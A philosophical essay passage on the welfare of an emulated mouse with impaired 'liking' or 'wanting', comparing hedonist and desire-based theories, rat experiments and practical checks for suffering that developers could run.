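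That has the awkward consequence that developers could raise an emulated mouse's welfare from −5 to 0 by deleting its desire for sugar instead of supplying virtual sugar. On Pallies's view, deleting an attraction would bring no such gain, though deleting an aversion would. This is easier to accept, because a mouse distressed about having no food would plausibly be better off without the distress.

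### Explaining pleasure by desire

The dispute between hedonists and desire theorists would matter less if pleasure were itself a matter of desire, as Heathwood (2006) argues in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*. A massage, the warmth of the sun and the taste of a beer can all be pleasant, but they don't seem to share any one feeling. Heathwood argues that in each case the person wants to be having the sensation, and that this is what the sensations have in common.

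More exactly, a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if its subject, at that time, wants that very sensation to be occurring, and wants it for its own sake. Each condition rules out a counterexample. If you clean a wound with alcohol, you may want it to sting, but only because the sting shows the alcohol is working, so the sting isn't a pleasure. Or you may long for a cereal you loved as a child, buy a box and find it far too sweet. You wanted a taste of that kind beforehand, but you don't want this one now that you have it.

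The rat experiments are a problem for this theory if desire means "wanting". Berridge and Robinson's depleted rats would not eat but showed normal hedonic reactions to sugar, so they seem to have had pleasure without desire. Rats with an electrode in the hypothalamus ate much more, but their hedonic reactions did not increase, so they seem to have had more desire without more pleasure.

Heathwood could reply that desire, in the sense this theory uses, is favoring something, or giving it a mental "thumbs up", and that we can favor things we already have. A rat that never walks to its food bowl could still favor the taste of sugar in its mouth, and one that devours its food could fail to favor the taste, like the adult with the cereal.

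The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test in animals. Heathwood remarks that we readily say a rat ran to a trap because it desired the cheese. But running to a trap is a form of pursuit, which the experiments separated from hedonic reactions. If pursuit doesn't reveal the desire that matters, the best remaining evidence is the licking, which researchers already use to measure "liking". Favoring a taste while it lasts then looks very much like "liking" it, and it's no longer clear whether desire explains pleasure or the reverse.

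Carruthers objects more generally that it is unclear what it could mean to desire something you know you already have. Heathwood gives an everyday example of such a desire. A man's dirty car is standing in the rain, and when a friend suggests that he would prefer it in the garage, he answers that he wants it right where it is. Carruthers also points out that people enjoy finishing an onerous task without wanting to carry on with it. This counts against theories that treat pleasure as a desire for an experience to continue, but Heathwood's theory requires only a desire for the present sensation.

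Depression may provide a harder case. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies imagines Barbara, who is depressed without knowing it and is watching a sport she has enjoyed before. She asks the bartender to leave the game on and he agrees, but she feels completely numb. She wants the game on and knows that it is on, yet she isn't pleased. Smithies concludes that Heathwood is wrong to propose that being pleased about something is just wanting it to be so while believing that it is.

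Heathwood could answer that Barbara's desire is merely behavioral. Smithies replies that satisfying it would normally bring her pleasure and that depression is only blocking this effect. If Heathwood counted only desires that bring pleasure whenever people believe they have got what they wanted, the theory would risk becoming trivial. This is a good point, but the example isn't decisive because Barbara may not want to watch for its own sake. She wants to keep watching in the hope that she will start to enjoy it.

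If pleasure reduces to desire, much of the disagreement about the four profiles disappears. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the most plausible forms of hedonism and desire theory are then equivalent. Hedonists and desire theorists should agree that a mouse with "liking" but no "wanting" can have a good life if someone keeps giving it things it enjoys.

### Explaining desire by pleasure

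Smithies reverses the explanation. To desire something is to feel pleasure in what you imagine when you imagine it, or at least to have a disposition to feel it. (Displeasure at imagining the opposite also counts.)

The definition refers to imagining an outcome rather than getting it because some desires vanish once the outcome is certain. In Smithies's example, Charlotte wants to see the same sport again but would lose interest as soon as she learned that she would see it, or that she never would. She doesn't tend to feel pleased when she believes she will see it, but she enjoys the thought of it, which is enough for a desire.

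The more common view is that to desire something is to be disposed to pursue it. Quinn's radio man is a counterexample, because he pursues something without seeing any point in it. Smithies argues that his urge isn't a desire, because desiring something for itself always gives us some reason to act, and the urge gives him none. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers show that someone can also have a desire without any tendency to act. These imaginary creatures are rooted to the ground and can't do anything, but they care deeply about the weather. If they enjoy the thought of sunshine, it is natural to say that they want it.

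Smithies applies the theory to Berridge's rats. If they eat eagerly without enjoying either the food or the thought of it, they are in the same position as the radio man. They have motivation but no desire. Berridge's quotation marks leave room for this, since "wanting" need not be a desire in the everyday sense. (Smithies credits extra dopamine with making rats eat food they find disgusting. The evidence for that comes from electrodes in the hypothalamus, which affect much besides dopamine.)

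The rats might enjoy the prospect of food even if they don't enjoy eating it, in which case they would desire the food after all. Smithies thinks this unlikely but cites no direct evidence. When Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats saw the salt lever, most made hedonic mouth or paw movements before they had tasted any salt while deprived. Researchers could test Smithies's view by looking for the same movements when rats with extra dopamine meet a food cue. If the rats approached the cue without making these movements, that would support Smithies.

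The theory also changes what is wrong with losing "wanting", because a dopamine-depleted rat could still desire sugar if it can imagine the taste and enjoy the thought. Like a Weather Watcher, it would have a desire but do nothing to satisfy it. Giving it sugar would then benefit it on a desire theory as well as on hedonism. Smithies accepts that some simple animals may be unable to imagine anything, in which case they would have pleasures but no desires.

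Berridge and Kringelbach suggested that depressed people undervalue rewards when they think about them but can still enjoy a sweet taste. If so, depressed people may have lost desires in Smithies's sense but kept the pleasures.

### Strong "wanting" with no "liking"

Theories disagree most about an animal that works hard for sugar it doesn't enjoy:

| Profile | Hedonism | Desire theory that counts "wanting" | Desire theory that counts only genuine attraction |
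|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | Good | Good | Good |
| Only "liking" | Good if someone supplies rewards | Neutral | Good if the animal is still attracted to the rewards and gets them |
| Only "wanting" | Neutral at best, bad if the effort is unpleasant | Good while rewards keep coming | Neutral at best, bad if the animal is averse to the effort |
| Neither | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

On two of these three views, an animal with only "wanting" is no better off than one with neither component, and it is worse off if it finds the striving unpleasant. In the invented example, the mouse that kept working scored −15 and the inert one scored 0. If the mouse didn't mind the work, both would score 0.

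Wanting a reward without liking it is probably still bad for an animal. Effort can be tiring, and a reward that never satisfies may be frustrating. The craving may also hurt, as it would for Parfit's addict if the drug were late. The pursuit takes time that the animal could spend on things it still enjoys. The woman who stimulated her own brain all day neglected her family and felt anxious. Patient B-19 protested when the experimenters took his button away, whether or not he had enjoyed pressing it.

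A desire theorist who counts "wanting" could also try to avoid the favorable verdict by using a timing condition. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* proposes that a desire is satisfied only if the wanting and the getting happen at the same time. This would exclude an animal whose "wanting" disappears as soon as it gets the sugar, but not the rats with electrodes, which were still eating avidly while they had food in their mouths. To deny that those rats benefited, the theorist also needs something like Heathwood's restriction to genuine attraction.

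Developers could easily create this profile by accident, by turning up the dopamine signals of an animal that has lost both components.

### Absent pleasure and suffering

An animal that gets no pleasure from sugar may not be suffering. It might find sugar as neutral as water. Shriver argues in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* that pleasure and suffering are different kinds of experience, not opposite ends of one scale.

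Part of the argument concerns the brain. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline, can leave people saying that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them. Johansen and Fields found that exciting this region in rats made them avoid a location even though nothing there had hurt them. Inhibiting it stopped rats from avoiding a location where something had. The insula also seems to contribute to the unpleasantness of pain. The site that seems most necessary for pleasure is the ventral pallidum, so an animal could lose pleasure without any change in its capacity to suffer. (The separation isn't complete, since the insula also contains a hedonic hotspot.)

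Shriver also argues that suffering has a more direct connection with welfare than pleasure does, because only suffering is necessarily linked to desire. If you are suffering, you necessarily want it to stop, although you may want something else more. A captured soldier, for example, can want the pain to end and still refuse to reveal where the other troops are. Berridge's rats, by contrast, could apparently enjoy sugar without any motivation to get it.

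The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. The cingulate experiments used avoidance to measure both whether the rats found something unpleasant and whether they wanted to get away from it, so the experiments could hardly have shown one without the other. When dislike is measured separately, it sometimes seems to occur without the desire to escape. Shriver cites the rats with electrodes, which kept eating while their faces showed dislike. These rats may have wanted the taste to stop but kept eating because of a stronger urge. However, the same reasoning would let someone insist that the depleted rats still had a weak desire for sugar.

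Suffering may also deserve more weight than pleasure. In a diary study by Larsen that Shriver describes, people recorded their feelings for 56 days. On days when outside raters judged the good and bad events to be about evenly matched, people reported more negative feeling than positive. James Griffin suggests that if pain matters more than pleasure, we can still measure both on one scale of welfare by adjusting the units. A bad experience could therefore outweigh the loss of a good one that seems equal to it.

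The difference between few hedonic reactions and many aversive ones is therefore very important for an emulated mouse. A mouse that reacts to sugar as it does to water may have lost a pleasure, but one that gapes at sugar, as rats do after damage to the rear of the ventral pallidum, may find every sweet meal unpleasant. Neither a taste test nor a lever task can rule out pain or fear from some other cause.

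### Reading welfare from the price an animal will pay

Animal welfare researchers often judge how much something matters to an animal by how hard the animal will work to get it. Franks explains that this practice borrows an assumption from behavioral economics, that individuals place a higher value on things they will give up more to get. The practice has been useful because without some such test, people would have to guess what a mouse needs from what they themselves would want in a cage.

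How hard an animal will work for something depends heavily on "wanting" and on how much effort deters the animal. A mouse that "wants" sugar but doesn't enjoy it would work hard for it, while a mouse that enjoys sugar but has lost "wanting" would barely work for it. Researchers who judged by effort would conclude that sugar matters greatly to the first mouse and that the second could do without it. According to hedonism, both conclusions are wrong, because only the second mouse enjoys the sugar.

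Franks raises the problem that poor welfare changes what animals want, even in animals with no brain damage. In the 1960s, researchers found that rats were highly motivated to get opioids, but when Alexander and colleagues later housed rats together in complex surroundings, the rats avoided the drugs. The earlier finding alone could easily have led people to infer that opioids belong in a good life for a rat. Poor welfare can also remove a want. Franks cites studies in which pigs and horses with poor welfare were not motivated by sugar water, which researchers usually assume is rewarding.

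We can then either give an animal what it wants or change what it wants. Franks and colleagues found that some rats cared much more than others about keeping their surroundings dark, which is safer for them, and that these rats were also the least stressed. A rat that shows little interest in darkness may simply have a different temperament, or it may be coping badly, and we can't tell which from its choices. We should leave it alone in the first case and help it to care more in the second. Franks argues that researchers need to state explicitly which motivations they would expect in a healthy animal.

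Developers of an emulation could compare what it wants with what the mouse wanted before it was scanned. If the mouse used to work for sugar and the emulation doesn't, the change is more likely a fault than temperament. But a mouse from a small, bare cage may already have had distorted wants, and a perfect copy would inherit them. An empty virtual chamber could also distort the wants of an otherwise healthy emulation.

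Tests of how hard an animal will work for a reward are also a poor way to find out how much it would value having any choice at all, because it has to learn, choose and work just to take part. Franks argues that going from no choice to some choice may matter a great deal to captive animals. A caretaker who put sugar directly into a mouse's mouth would give it the pleasure but not the choice.

### If the "liking" is unfelt or the emulation is not conscious

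Hedonic reactions in an emulation might occur without felt pleasure, either because its "liking" is unconscious or because it has no experiences at all. A hedonist who counts only felt pleasure would give these reactions no value. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else could make the emulation's life go well or badly.

In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies holds that an individual matters morally for its own sake only if it can consciously feel positive or negative about things. An unconscious emulation doesn't meet this condition, and neither do David Chalmers's imaginary Vulcans, which see, hear and think but have no pleasure, pain or emotion.

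Chalmers argues that Vulcans do matter, because it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies agrees that this would be monstrous, but points out that destroying a rainforest for convenience would also be monstrous, even though a rainforest has no welfare. To show that consciousness isn't enough for welfare, Smithies describes the Blob, a creature that drifts along the sea floor and perceives things without caring about any of them. If it sees something red, it may think "That is red", but it feels nothing about it. It is hard to see how we could benefit or harm it. Chalmers could answer that we would harm it by taking away its consciousness, but the Blob is indifferent even to its own survival.

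Smithies notes that depression and anhedonia reduce the capacity for feeling without removing it. An emulated mouse that could no longer enjoy sugar might still feel pain, fear or the comfort of a nest, so losing its "liking" for sugar would be no reason to stop caring about its welfare.

In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) argues that even an unconscious individual might have welfare. Mogensen accepts that only desires like Heathwood's genuine attractions make a life better, and proposes that these desires involve a positive affective state, such as an emotion. This excludes corporations, which pursue goals but have no emotions. It may not exclude an unconscious emulation, because Mogensen argues that emotions needn't be conscious.

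Some of the evidence comes from the experiment in which unseen faces changed how much people drank without changing their reported mood. This evidence is weak, because the faces may have changed "wanting" without producing any unfelt positive emotion. But Carruthers, like Mogensen, accepts unconscious states of this kind. He thinks pleasure can be unconscious, and gives the example of signals the brain receives from the gut in response to sugar and fat.

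Even if unfelt emotions exist, they may not matter. Mogensen's argument that they do relies on a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan. A scientist on another planet has caught a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother rushes up and begs for its life. We know that the robots aren't conscious, but cutting up the child still seems wrong. Kagan takes this to show that having goals is enough to matter morally. Mogensen replies that we are moved by the robots' emotion, since companies have goals too and we feel nothing similar when one is broken up. But Mogensen admits that we may not be able to imagine the case coherently. This is a serious weakness, because anyone who imagines a desperate mother is likely to imagine that she feels something.

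The body may matter as well. Mogensen points out that on many theories, emotion involves the brain monitoring bodily changes, such as a faster heartbeat. On those theories, a chatbot without a body is a poor candidate for emotion. An emulated mouse would be a better candidate if its virtual body sent realistic signals from the heart and gut, while a body with only a mouth and paws might not be enough. But Mogensen also suggests that such theories may describe only how emotions arise in living brains.

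### What a developer should check first

Nobody has yet had to make this decision about an emulated mouse, so this advice is inferred from these arguments. Developers who are unsure which theory is right should look for signs of suffering before they measure "liking" or "wanting". Hedonists and desire theorists disagree about how bad it is to lose "wanting", but both can agree that suffering is bad, since anyone who suffers wants it to stop. Any suffering also continues while the developers investigate. If the emulation turns out not to be conscious, checking for suffering first will probably have lost them only a little time.

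Developers could watch for signs of suffering, such as gaping or other aversive reactions to sugar or water, repeated attempts to escape, and unusually high activity in the emulated anterior cingulate and insula compared with recordings from living mice at rest. None of these is conclusive. The brainstem can produce gaping on its own, and a mouse that has lost motivation might suffer without trying to escape. If several signs appear together, the developers should save the emulation's state and stop the run. They can then look for the fault in the saved data without running the emulation.

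The diagnostic tests could cause suffering. Quinine may taste bad to the emulation, and pairing a taste with illness may make it feel sick. Developers should begin with sugar and water and use the harsher tests only if they need them. They should also limit the number of copies, because each copy given simulated nausea might feel ill.

Developers should test "liking" next, before they try to restore "wanting". If the mouse still enjoys sugar, they can put some in its mouth while they work on its motivation. If it doesn't, they should repair "liking" first, because motivating it to work harder for sugar it doesn't enjoy might only add effort and frustration.
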